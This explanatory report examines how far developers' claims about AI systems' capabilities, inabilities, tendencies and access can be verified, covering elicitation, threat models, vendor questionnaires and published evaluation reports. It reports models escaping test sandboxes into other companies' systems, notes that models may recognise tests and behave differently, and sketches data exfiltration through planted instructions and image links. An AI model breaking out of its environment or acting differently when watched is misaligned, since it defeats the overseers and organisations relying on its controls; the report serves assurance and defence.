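# Developer assurances about what an AI system can and cannot do, and how far they can be verified without independent evaluation

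## What developers claim, and what would count as verifying it

An assurance about an AI system is a statement by its developer, meant for others to rely on, about what the system can do, cannot do, will not do or has access to. For example, a firm selling an office assistant might tell a customer's security team that the assistant cannot reach the internet. The company that trained the underlying language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue any text it is given) might tell a regulator that the model could not help anyone build a weapon. Recipients use these statements to decide what to buy, connect or permit, often without having tested the system themselves.

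Engineers have long given assurances about aircraft and reactors, usually in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why the method transfers badly to AI. An engineer can check a finished aircraft control system against its specification, but developers don't write a language model's abilities line by line. They train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do.

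The developer's own knowledge comes largely from tests, which can overstate or understate what a system can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives reasons for both errors in benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Benchmark tasks resemble the ones developers train on and leave out the complications of real work, which makes the system look more capable than it is. But benchmarks can also miss what a system could do, because testers running hundreds of tasks cannot step in each time a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops it for reasons unrelated to its ability.

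### Five kinds of claim

"It solves these programming tasks" is a capability claim, meaning a claim about what a system can do when someone competent tries to get it to do it. Such claims are the easiest to support, because anyone with access can set the task and watch. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats a completed task as conclusive evidence that the system can do at least that much. Testers have to rule out a lucky guess and an answer already present in the training data, but those are ordinary precautions. Claims about broader ability are harder to support. A system that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but it may not do as well on real work, which is not drawn from the set.

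A developer who says a system "cannot help with that" is making an inability claim, which means the system cannot do the task however anyone prompts or equips it within stated limits. No finite number of failures proves this, because the testers may not have drawn out an ability the system has. Drawing out an ability is usually called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Much of it happens in the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and further tries.

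Barnett and Thiergart give a good example, now a couple of years old. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in finding and exploiting software flaws. Project Naptime then put a different scaffold around the unchanged model, which exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Anyone who had read the 5% as the model's upper limit would have been badly wrong.

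*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the premises behind a serious claim that a system cannot do something. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, must have found the strategies that matter, be about as good at finding them as the real adversaries, and have turned them into stand-in tasks. The system must fail those tasks even after training aimed at passing them, such training must reliably bring out abilities, and the failures must persist as the system changes. Several of these premises concern the testers more than the system.

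Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an idealised evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish a weaker system from a stronger one that can imitate it exactly. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a system lacks an ability must therefore assume that the system is cooperating. Evaluators can still use statistics to bound the success rate on tasks like those in the test, but this is a narrower claim than saying the ability is absent.

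Occasionally, the way a system was built is enough to show that it cannot do something. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early text model whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. The paper calls this example trivial, and the inability claims that worry regulators are rarely of this kind.

"It will not do that" is a claim about propensity, meaning what a system tends to do in given circumstances rather than what it could do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about). Systems with similar abilities differed in these tendencies, and the differences predictably changed their performance on tasks. Tendencies also change with instructions. The method in *A Battery for AI Propensity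 Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, to shift a system along a scale from −3 to +3.

A claim about propensity should therefore be tested by measuring how often the system behaves as claimed in conditions that resemble actual use. A refusal in a chat window is evidence of propensity, though it is easy to report as an inability. A single violation refutes an unqualified claim that a system "will not" do something. Good behaviour under test supports such a claim only weakly because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

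"It has no internet access" is a claim about an affordance, a means of action available to a system through its surroundings, such as a tool, a credential or a network connection. Whoever runs the machine can check this claim directly by inspecting the firewall rules, the list of tools and the account's permissions. The strongest arrangement for limiting affordances is a sandbox, a computing environment that engineers cut off from other systems and, usually, from the internet. Inspection can still miss something, since a permitted tool may have a connection that nobody listed, so Lee and colleagues also mention adversarial testing. Regulators have begun to ask about affordances separately. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

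"It only follows instructions" is a claim about agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals over several steps and acts on the world without step-by-step instruction. Agency in this sense doesn't imply consciousness. Lee and colleagues give a model sentence: "System X cannot initiate tasks or alter parameters without explicit human instruction." This combines a claim about an affordance (whether a timer or an incoming message can start the system without a person) with a claim about a propensity (whether the system keeps to the task once started). Often it also reports design intent, what the developer meant the system to do and not do, as recorded in specifications, settings or instructions. A specification is good evidence of what the developer intended but weak evidence of how the system behaves. To check its behavior, someone has to give the system long tasks with working tools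 and read the log of each step.

### The model and the deployed system

In all these claims, "the AI" is an unclear term. It may mean the model, which is the trained network by itself, or the deployed system, which also includes the scaffold, standing instructions, tools, permissions and users. Mahran allows either meaning, provided one chooses between them. If "the AI" is the model alone, a tool's output is only more input to the same model. If it is the whole deployed system, adding a tool makes a different system, and claims about that system have to be established separately.

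The claim "it cannot send e-mail" can be true of a language model and false of a product built on it. The model only turns text into text. But an office assistant may include a scaffold, software that scans the model's output for a command in a set format and calls the mail server when it finds one. The assistant can then send e-mail, although the model has not changed. An engineer thinking of the model and a customer thinking of the assistant could both agree with the claim but understand it differently.

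A finding about a model can also fail to describe the system built around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model with worrying abilities may do little harm inside strong controls, while a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still contribute to harm inside a scaffold that chains many tool calls. They add that developers run many versions at once, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so an accurate finding about the flagship can mislead about the rest. The European Commission applies the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code of practice to models and not to systems, yet asks providers in the recitals to consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs.

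### How assurances go wrong

A developer may make a claim it knows is false, or it may be honestly mistaken, for example because it tested the system with a weak scaffold. A claim may also be true when made but false a month later, or so vague that no result could count against it.

Looseness is the easiest of these faults to detect, since it takes only reading. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes asking what exactly the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. One of its examples is "graduate-level reasoning", a phrase that developers have supported with scores on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions. A tester can measure arithmetic accuracy directly, but reasoning is an abstraction, so a developer who claims it needs to argue that the score is evidence of it.

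It can be hard to notice when an audit finding is out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting filters, instructions, tools and the routing of requests between models. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another firm's model, which that firm can update without notice, so the customer may not hear of the change. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, lists adding web search as an example of a change that should prompt a new test.

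Deceit is harder to detect than error. Running a test again may expose a mistake, but a developer that means to deceive chooses which tests, versions and documents the checker sees. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels. The two that aim to address deliberate deception are not yet feasible.

### A scale of checking

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. How thoroughly people do this varies widely. It involves two kinds of document, system cards and attestations. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. An attestation is a signed record, made by hardware or by a person, stating that something ran or is true.

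| Step | What the checker does | What can still go unnoticed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the developer's word | Reads the assurance | Any error or deceit | Anyone |
| Reading its evidence | Compares the assurance with the system card | Tests left out, weak elicitation | Anyone with the expertise |
| Checking its records | Examines settings, logs, transcripts and attestations | Missing records, or records of another configuration | The customer, for its own deployment; an outsider with special access, for the developer's internal records |
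| Repeating its test | Runs the same test on the same configuration | Faults in the design of the test | Any competent party with access |
| Designing one's own test | Chooses tasks, tools, effort and pass mark | Whatever the tester did not think of | An independent evaluator |

Independent evaluation is testing by a party that chooses its own methods and reports its own conclusions without depending on the developer for either. Only the bottom row of the table requires it by definition. Checking a developer's internal records may require it in practice, since customers rarely see them. Repeating a test does not require it, but the repeat uses the original test's design. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of validating the ones a company has picked.

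NIST, the American standards agency, has a programme that does part of this verification by testing models on data they have not seen before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But the AI Security Institute has said that the science is too new for outside tests to certify a system as safe, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

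The kind of claim determines how far down the table a buyer needs to go. Records can settle most questions about affordances. A repeated test, or even a single demonstration, is enough to verify a narrow capability. Evidence about inability, propensity and agency, however, depends largely on how hard the testers tried and which circumstances they chose. If the developer decided both, a reader of its results is still trusting the developer.

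### One sentence, rewritten

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of AI safety cases. They found that many claims lacked a defined threshold and that at most a tenth of the studies tied claims to monitoring after release. They propose that each claim include its thresholds, its standards of evidence and the changes that would require a fresh check.

"The assistant cannot send data outside the company" has none of these. It does not distinguish an assistant without the means to send from one that declines to, and "outside" has no stated boundary. A testable version, with invented particulars, might read:

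> On 7 October 2026 the assistant runs model version M under configuration 14. It has three tools (mail search, document search and calendar reading) and an account without permission to send mail or share files. Its host can open connections only to the company's document server and to the model provider, which receives every prompt. The chat window loads no outside links or images. The claim fails if one marked record reaches any other address. In the past two weeks, five testers who were allowed to plant instructions in mail and documents made 400 attempts to cause this, and none succeeded. The claim does not cover text that an employee copies out by hand. It expires on 7 January 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, permissions, chat window or network rules change.

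Most of what the old claim said the assistant "cannot" do is now expressed as affordances, which the customer's own administrators can check by reading the account permissions and firewall rules. The line about images is included because a web address can carry data. If a reply contains an image link, the employee's browser may send the data out without the assistant's host opening any connection. The 400 attempts call for outsiders, or at least testers whom the vendor did not instruct.

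In this deployment, every prompt sends data from the company to the model provider, so the original sentence was false on its plain meaning, and no test was needed to show this. Any assurance about whether the provider keeps that data is separate and concerns machines the customer cannot inspect.

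## How security teams come to rely on engineers' statements

Security teams usually ask the engineers who built or installed an AI system what it connects to, rather than working it out themselves. The answer goes into a threat model, a list of what could go wrong and how. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) describes the usual order of work: the team sets out the system's architecture, looks for threats to each component, then plans a defence against each threat. An error in the first step carries through to the others. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), developers and software architects do this work alongside security specialists, so the engineer who describes the system may also help decide what threatens it.

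Suppose an engineer draws a diagram connecting an office assistant to the mail archive and the document server, and says it has no route to the internet. The security team then has no reason to list "the assistant sends documents to an outside address" as a threat, and nobody plans a defence against it. If the engineer is wrong, the omission is hard to notice later because the finished threat model has no entry for that threat.

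The security team then bases the assistant's permissions and monitoring on the engineer's description. If no data can leave, there seems little harm in letting the assistant read the whole mail archive instead of one folder, or in saving money by not logging its network traffic. Both decisions are sensible if the engineer is right, but otherwise the assistant can send anything in the archive outside the company, and the company has no record of what left.

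Teams usually do threat modelling early in development, when the design is still easy to change and the engineer is describing a plan. Six months later, an administrator may give the assistant a web search tool by changing one setting. Unless someone reopens the threat model, the permissions will still be based on the old plan.

### How an assurance changes the reading of an alert

The figures in this example are illustrative. A monitoring tool raises an alert suggesting that the assistant has sent traffic out of the company's network. The probability of such an alert is 0.5 if the assistant has a route out and 0.01 if it does not, in which case the cause is something harmless, such as a mislabelled machine.

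How the team should interpret the alert depends on how likely it thinks the statement "no route out" is to be true. Imagine 100,000 companies whose engineers have all said this. If the statement is true at 99.9% of them, 100 companies have a route, and 50 of those get the alert. But 999 of the 99,900 companies without a route get it too, so only 50 of the 1,049 alerts, about 5%, come from a company with a route.

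If the statement is true in only 95% of the companies, 5,000 have a route. Of these, 2,500 get the alert, and there are also 950 false alarms, so the chance that an alert comes from a company with a route is 72%. If the statement were true in 99% of the companies, that chance would be about a third.

The monitoring tool and the alert are the same in each case, and only the trust in the engineer differs. An analyst who opens alerts only when they have at least a 10% chance of being real would close this one if they were more than about 99.8% confident in the engineer's statement. That may be a mistake even if the 5% estimate is right, since checking the firewall might take ten minutes and the archive might hold every contract the company has signed. A second alert, independent of the first and equally reliable, would raise the estimate from 5% to about 71%, but an analyst who closed the first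 as a false alarm may have also written a rule that hides the second.

Few security teams could justify treating engineers' statements as 99.9% reliable. Even a team that had checked 200 statements and found every one correct would not have enough evidence, because a 1% error rate would still produce that result about one time in seven.

Beliefs about what a system can access also affect where people look for incidents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found the break-ins described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) by searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Later, while gathering records for an outside evaluator, the company found a set of transcripts that this automated search had missed. Claude had internet access in those too, and they contained a fourth incident.

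The right people can also receive a warning and fail to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments before the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This does not establish that misplaced trust in the test environment was the reason.

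### When the product comes from a vendor

A company that buys an assistant has no engineer of its own to ask, so it usually begins by sending the vendor a questionnaire. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines one such form, the GovAI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions that more than 300 public bodies use. The study draws on 39 completed copies and interviews with 19 people from vendors and government agencies.

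Of the 39 vendors' forms, 21 gave no performance results. Most of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number for it. Another form claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Vendors were better at explaining what the product was for, and 16 forms got full marks on that.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition of governments behind the form publishes completed copies in a searchable registry, which some vendors treated as advertising, including one that wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worried about competitors and legal risk. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, leaving each agency to judge its accuracy. Some buyers did not want technical evidence, and one official cared only about whether the product solved the problem.

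Some of these forms were public and others were restricted, so vendors may disclose more in a questionnaire that only one buyer will read. Kuehnert and colleagues also found that some agencies followed up on vague answers. If a vendor writes that it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process", for example, the agency can ask what the reviewers do. This works well when someone at the agency knows what to ask next.

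Agencies often rely on certificates, such as SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a service company's controls) or the ISO standards for managing information security. Certificates are better evidence than a questionnaire when an outsider has done the checks. A large property firm told interviewers for the official British *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) that it now requires new suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. It chose this certificate because auditors test the supplier's infrastructure and "it's not just self-reported".

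Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. A vendor could meet all five requirements and still sell an assistant that follows instructions in a hostile message to forward confidential mail. Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour or its suitability for a particular use. Certification is unfinished even for AI security. In 2026 the British government told Parliament that it was still working on a conformity assessment, the procedure for checking whether a product meets the AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

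The buyer may also read the system card, though it covers the underlying model and not the vendor's product. The contract comes last and can entitle the buyer to compensation if an assurance proves false. This gives the vendor a reason to be careful, but it is not new evidence that the assurance is true.

By the time a buyer's security team adds the product to its threat model, it may have a questionnaire, a certificate, a system card and a signed contract that all appear to agree. But the certificate and the system card may not address a claim such as "the assistant cannot send data outside the company", and the questionnaire and the contract may both repeat what one engineer at the vendor said. In that case, the questionnaire and the contract should count as one statement.

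The buyer may also have its own customers to reassure. One of fifteen people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that even after visiting a supplier's data centre and examining its systems, they would still have to trust that it was secure, and so could not assure their own clients. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) calls this "inheritance risk", meaning the inability to assure the integrity of third-party products. Respondents to its survey ranked it first among supply-chain risks.

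### How many organisations check

Survey results are very different, partly because the questions and respondents differ. Three useful surveys are the World Economic Forum's, the British government's, and one that the insurer QBE paid for, reported in *UK firms fear supplier AI cyber risks, QBE finds* (Mitchell, 2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives, security leaders and others in 92 countries | A process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment | 64% |
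| DSIT and the Home Office | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Security practices for managing AI risks | 24% |
| DSIT and the Home Office | 2,112 UK businesses | A formal review of risks from immediate suppliers | 15% (large firms 48%) |
| DSIT and the Home Office | The same 2,112 | A requirement that suppliers hold some certificate | 11% (large firms 41%) |
| Mitchell, on QBE's survey | UK businesses using AI | Assessment or audit of suppliers' AI systems | 28% |

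The share of respondents who assess their tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year. This may be progress, as the World Economic Forum presents it, but some of the change may come from who answered, because *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified respondents. The 64% includes 24% who assess a tool only once and 40% who review their tools periodically.

The British figure of 24% is lower partly because DSIT and the Home Office drew a random sample, and more than half of the businesses in it were micro businesses, the smallest size group. The 24% is also a share of a group that includes firms only considering AI, which have less reason to have a process yet.

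QBE's figures need more caution. As an insurer, QBE has an interest in making cyber risk look neglected. It also found that 97% of UK businesses were using or exploring AI, while the government's survey found that only 31% were using it, adopting it or actively considering it. The two surveys evidently covered different kinds of business or defined AI differently, so QBE's 28% figure probably does not apply to British firms in general.

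Respondents to these questions did not have to say whether they had tested the AI tool or only read about it. A "process to assess security" could mean a week of attempted attacks or just filing the vendor's questionnaire. The closest figure on trust in suppliers comes from a question about buying software of any kind, to which 38% of UK businesses answered that security was not a major concern because they bought from established companies.

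### When reliance is reasonable

Many of the firms in that 38% have little choice. The person responsible for cyber security had a dedicated IT role in only 3% of the micro businesses surveyed. Outside specialists are scarce too. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites a 2025 study that found 66 providers of AI security services in the country, compared with 960 for software security. It also cites a later count of 111 AI security providers. A small firm with one day a year for security would probably do better to spend it on passwords and phishing than on probing a large supplier's chatbot. Phishing had affected 38% of UK businesses in the previous year.

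An established supplier also has many other customers, and one of them will probably find any fault that shows up in ordinary use. Their use of the product is much weaker evidence against rare faults, or faults that depend on how a particular buyer has set it up.

The engineer who connected the assistant to a company's systems usually knows those connections better than a tester could learn them in a week, and has little reason to mislead colleagues. It is therefore sensible to rely on that engineer about which tools the assistant has. But the engineer may also say that the model could not find an unintended way out. That is a claim about what the model cannot do, and installing the assistant gives the engineer little evidence for it.

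Relying on an assurance becomes less reasonable as the stakes rise. A vendor's word may be enough for a chatbot that answers questions from public web pages. If the company using the chatbot later connects it to payroll, the old assurance now supports a decision nobody had in mind when they accepted it. When a check takes ten minutes, as reading a firewall rule often does, there is little reason to rely on anyone's word.

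Buyers sometimes adopt a product despite knowing about a security weakness. A manager at a medium-sized British company told the government's interviewers that a new customer database did not support multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The manager had pointed this out at the start, but the company adopted the database anyway.

### Controls instead of intent

After the testing incidents of 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, security practitioners gave similar advice. "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls," said Diana Kelley of Noma Security in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*. She recommended isolation, the least access the job requires, and a way to shut the system down. Experts at IBM said companies should define where an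 agent can act, what it can access and when it should stop. A threat hunter at the security firm Forescout, writing in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, called for networks that block every unapproved connection and for separate tests of each layer of defence.

All of these people work for companies that sell security or other technology, so the advice suits their employers. The advice is still good because it replaces a claim about what the system tends to do with one about what its tools and access allow it to do, which is easier to check.

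However, someone still has to check that the control works. Anthropic's test environment was supposed to be isolated, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. A team that relied on controls instead of intent would have relied on that isolation. The remedy is to test the control itself, for example by trying to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox.

Such a test would have found Anthropic's open connection, but it might well have missed the previously unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models used to get out. The better a model is at breaking out of a sandbox, the stronger the sandbox needs to be, so the team is again relying on a claim about what the model cannot do.

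Controls also help less when the assistant needs the dangerous permission to do its job. An assistant that answers customers' e-mail has to be able to send e-mail. The company can limit the addresses and the number of messages, but within those limits it relies on the assistant to send the right messages. It could have a person approve each one, but that would use up much of the time the assistant was meant to save.

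When a company buys an AI assistant, many of the controls run on the vendor's machines. The company can restrict the account it gives the assistant, but it usually learns about the other controls from the vendor's answers to the questionnaire.

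## What developers' published reports show

A company that buys an AI assistant can't inspect most of the vendor's controls, but it can read what the developers of the largest models publish about their tests. Even without running a model, a reviewer can check whether the published evidence supports the developer's claims.

### Results without a threshold

Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported about their models' dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* discusses one biological and one cyber example from each company. Stein-Perlman repeatedly found that the company published its test results and concluded that the model was safe enough, but did not explain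 what result would have been dangerous or why this one was not. The models often scored well on these tests of dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI tested o3, a model it released in April 2025, for biological risk. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI described the first as reaching saturation, meaning that o3's scores were too near the top to distinguish a good model from a better one. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded from these results that o3 was close to the threshold but not past it, or what results would have led it to a different conclusion.

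OpenAI may reasonably have judged that o3 could answer written questions about a virus but could not guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work, which is harder. But if beating the experts doesn't count as a sign of danger, it is hard to see what score on these tests would count. In that case the conclusion must rest on other evidence, and OpenAI should have said what it was.

Stein-Perlman's example from Anthropic concerns cyberattacks, for which Anthropic named two sets of exercises as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. In the first, network "capture the flag" challenges, the model has to break into practice machines and retrieve hidden text. Claude Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had solved none of the four. The second set used three simulated networks. Anthropic gave no score for Opus 4 on these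 and wrote only that it generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have done very well. Anthropic still considered dangerous cyber capabilities ruled out, but Stein-Perlman found its reasoning very unclear.

The missing threshold matters less when scores are low. Google DeepMind didn't publish its cyber thresholds either, but Stein-Perlman thought its models scored low enough to make the company's conclusion plausible.

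He also compared successive reports from the same company, which can reveal what neither shows alone. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that it no longer considered one of its biology benchmarks valid for ruling out danger, because the model had saturated it. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic gave the models' results as below the threshold and did not mention this judgement.

These are one person's readings, and Stein-Perlman calls his examples of weak elicitation cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. He also accepts that some of their unexplained choices may be justified. A commenter on the post defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests leave out things real work requires, such as long-term memory, so a model might have to score very high on them before it was dangerous. The commenter still thought Anthropic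 should be more open about its reasoning.

### Practice in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, readers had a technical report and a risk assessment from the company, as well as evaluations by the AI Security Institute and CETaS, a British research centre for security. But Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that key sections of the risk report were redacted and that the capability tests relied substantially on Anthropic's internal methods, so outsiders could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety. They chose this release as their example because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure available at the time.

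A redaction is better than an omission because it shows that the developer has written something on the point, but the reader still cannot judge the argument. In one sign of progress, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents for an evaluation so that others could repeat the test under the same conditions.

Vishwarupe and colleagues write that developers across the industry "almost never" publish the test protocol or the reasons for their threshold when they summarise red-team tests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Stein-Perlman found the same gap a year earlier. However, Vishwarupe and colleagues are arguing for a new rule and give no count to support "almost never". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also criticises public reports for lacking detail, but it cites work from 2025 for this, so it adds little about current practice.

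Claims about how models tend to behave have drawn similar criticism. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that tests of whether models behave as intended are less reliable than developers' system cards and risk reports suggest, partly because the models probably recognise that they are being tested.

### What the indexes count

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. In the latest edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the index team prepared reports for the other six, including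 Anthropic.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). As examples of what changed, Stanford University (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

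These scores are only a rough guide to safety evidence. The index covers 15 areas, including how companies acquire training data and what happens after release, so a company could lose many points for keeping its data secret and still describe its safety tests well. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that no major developer adequately disclosed how much of its test material the model had already seen in training, a finding that bears directly on claims about capability.

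The AI Agent Index is more useful here because it records safety testing separately. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 kinds of information on each of 30 widely used agents, which are products that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. The researchers worked from public documents and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests.

| What the researchers looked for | Agents out of 30 |
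|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Documented testing by third parties | 3 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The three agents with documented outside testing were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Developers were more willing to publish capability scores, often for agents whose safety results they had not disclosed.

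Only four agents had their own system card, although almost all of the 30 run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. HubSpot, which sells software for building office agents, reports that a security firm tried to break into its product, but it gives neither the firm's methods nor its results.

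A blank in the index means the researchers found nothing public. The developer may have tested the agent thoroughly and kept the results private. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The low response may reflect indifference to the index as much as a lack of tests.

### What a checkable report would contain

A reader can check a conclusion only if the developer has published enough detail about the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before proposing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can get full, half or no credit for each. The table lists the details that matter most for an inability claim.

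| Detail | Why a reader needs it | What earns full credit under STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An early version may be weaker than the released one | Naming the version tested and estimating any difference from the released model |
| Safeguards | A refusal can look like an inability | Listing the active safeguards and how hard testers tried to get round them |
| Scaffold | The same model may do much better with other tools | Describing the tools, prompts, scaffold and limits on computing |
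| Number of attempts | Real users can try again | Giving the number of runs, the most relevant scores and their uncertainty |
| Elicitation effort | Failure after a day's work is weaker evidence than failure after two months' | Describing the methods in detail, including any extra training |
| Human baseline | A score of 60% means little by itself | Giving people's scores, their number and qualifications, and the conditions they worked under |
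| Threshold | The reader must know what the score implies | Stating which scores would indicate or rule out the capability, and whether the developer chose them before the test |

STREAM also covers easily forgotten details, such as a sample question and whether the people interpreting the results disagreed. It is less strict than it could be on thresholds, because a developer that chose its threshold after seeing the score can still get full credit if it admits this. The admission is useful, but a threshold fixed beforehand is better evidence because the developer could not have adjusted it to fit the result.

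McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a good threshold with a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer states in advance that a lower score from the model would be strong evidence that it lacks expert-level ability, while a higher score would be only minor evidence of that ability and would call for more testing. A low score is stronger evidence than a high one because the test is easier than real laboratory work. If OpenAI had published a statement like this for each of o3's four tests, readers could have compared the scores with the thresholds.

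Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reviewers had helped write the standard. As precautions, two of them graded most of the tests separately before meeting to settle differences, and the reviewers sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

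Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No company gave an example question from its benchmarks, a full description of its elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Stein-Perlman also complained about the last omission, but this finding comes from a more systematic reading of reports on largely the same models.

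The reports also had different strengths. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Google DeepMind gave the uncertainty in its scores but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but not the uncertainty. Each developer could have improved its report by adding information that a competitor had included.

A missing baseline can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro on six tests only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is less exact. Google DeepMind may still have been right to conclude that the model could not yet take someone through the main bottlenecks in making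 a weapon, but the conclusion needed an argument because the model was doing about as well as experts.

The format of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers ran their harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would probably have concluded, wrongly, that o3 was no improvement on o1. The designers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

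STREAM v1 covers only benchmarks in one area of risk. Other proposals cover different kinds of report. For example, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* is a guide to the reports that some regulatory frameworks require on developers' internal use of their models.

### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have good reasons to leave some of this out. A test question about modifying a dangerous virus may help someone who wants to modify one, and an account of how testers got around the safeguards could help an attacker. Publishing test questions also risks putting the answers into later models' training data. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable.

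A short public report may also rest on much more internal evidence than it presents. Developers share many details with government testing bodies, and their own staff can read transcripts that outsiders never see. So if a report doesn't support its conclusion, the report is flawed, but the conclusion may still be correct.

Some developers also prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of applying a fixed rule. Reed and colleagues accept that this can be justified while the science is young. They suggest that the developer publish an indicative, revisable list of results that would raise its estimate of the risk.

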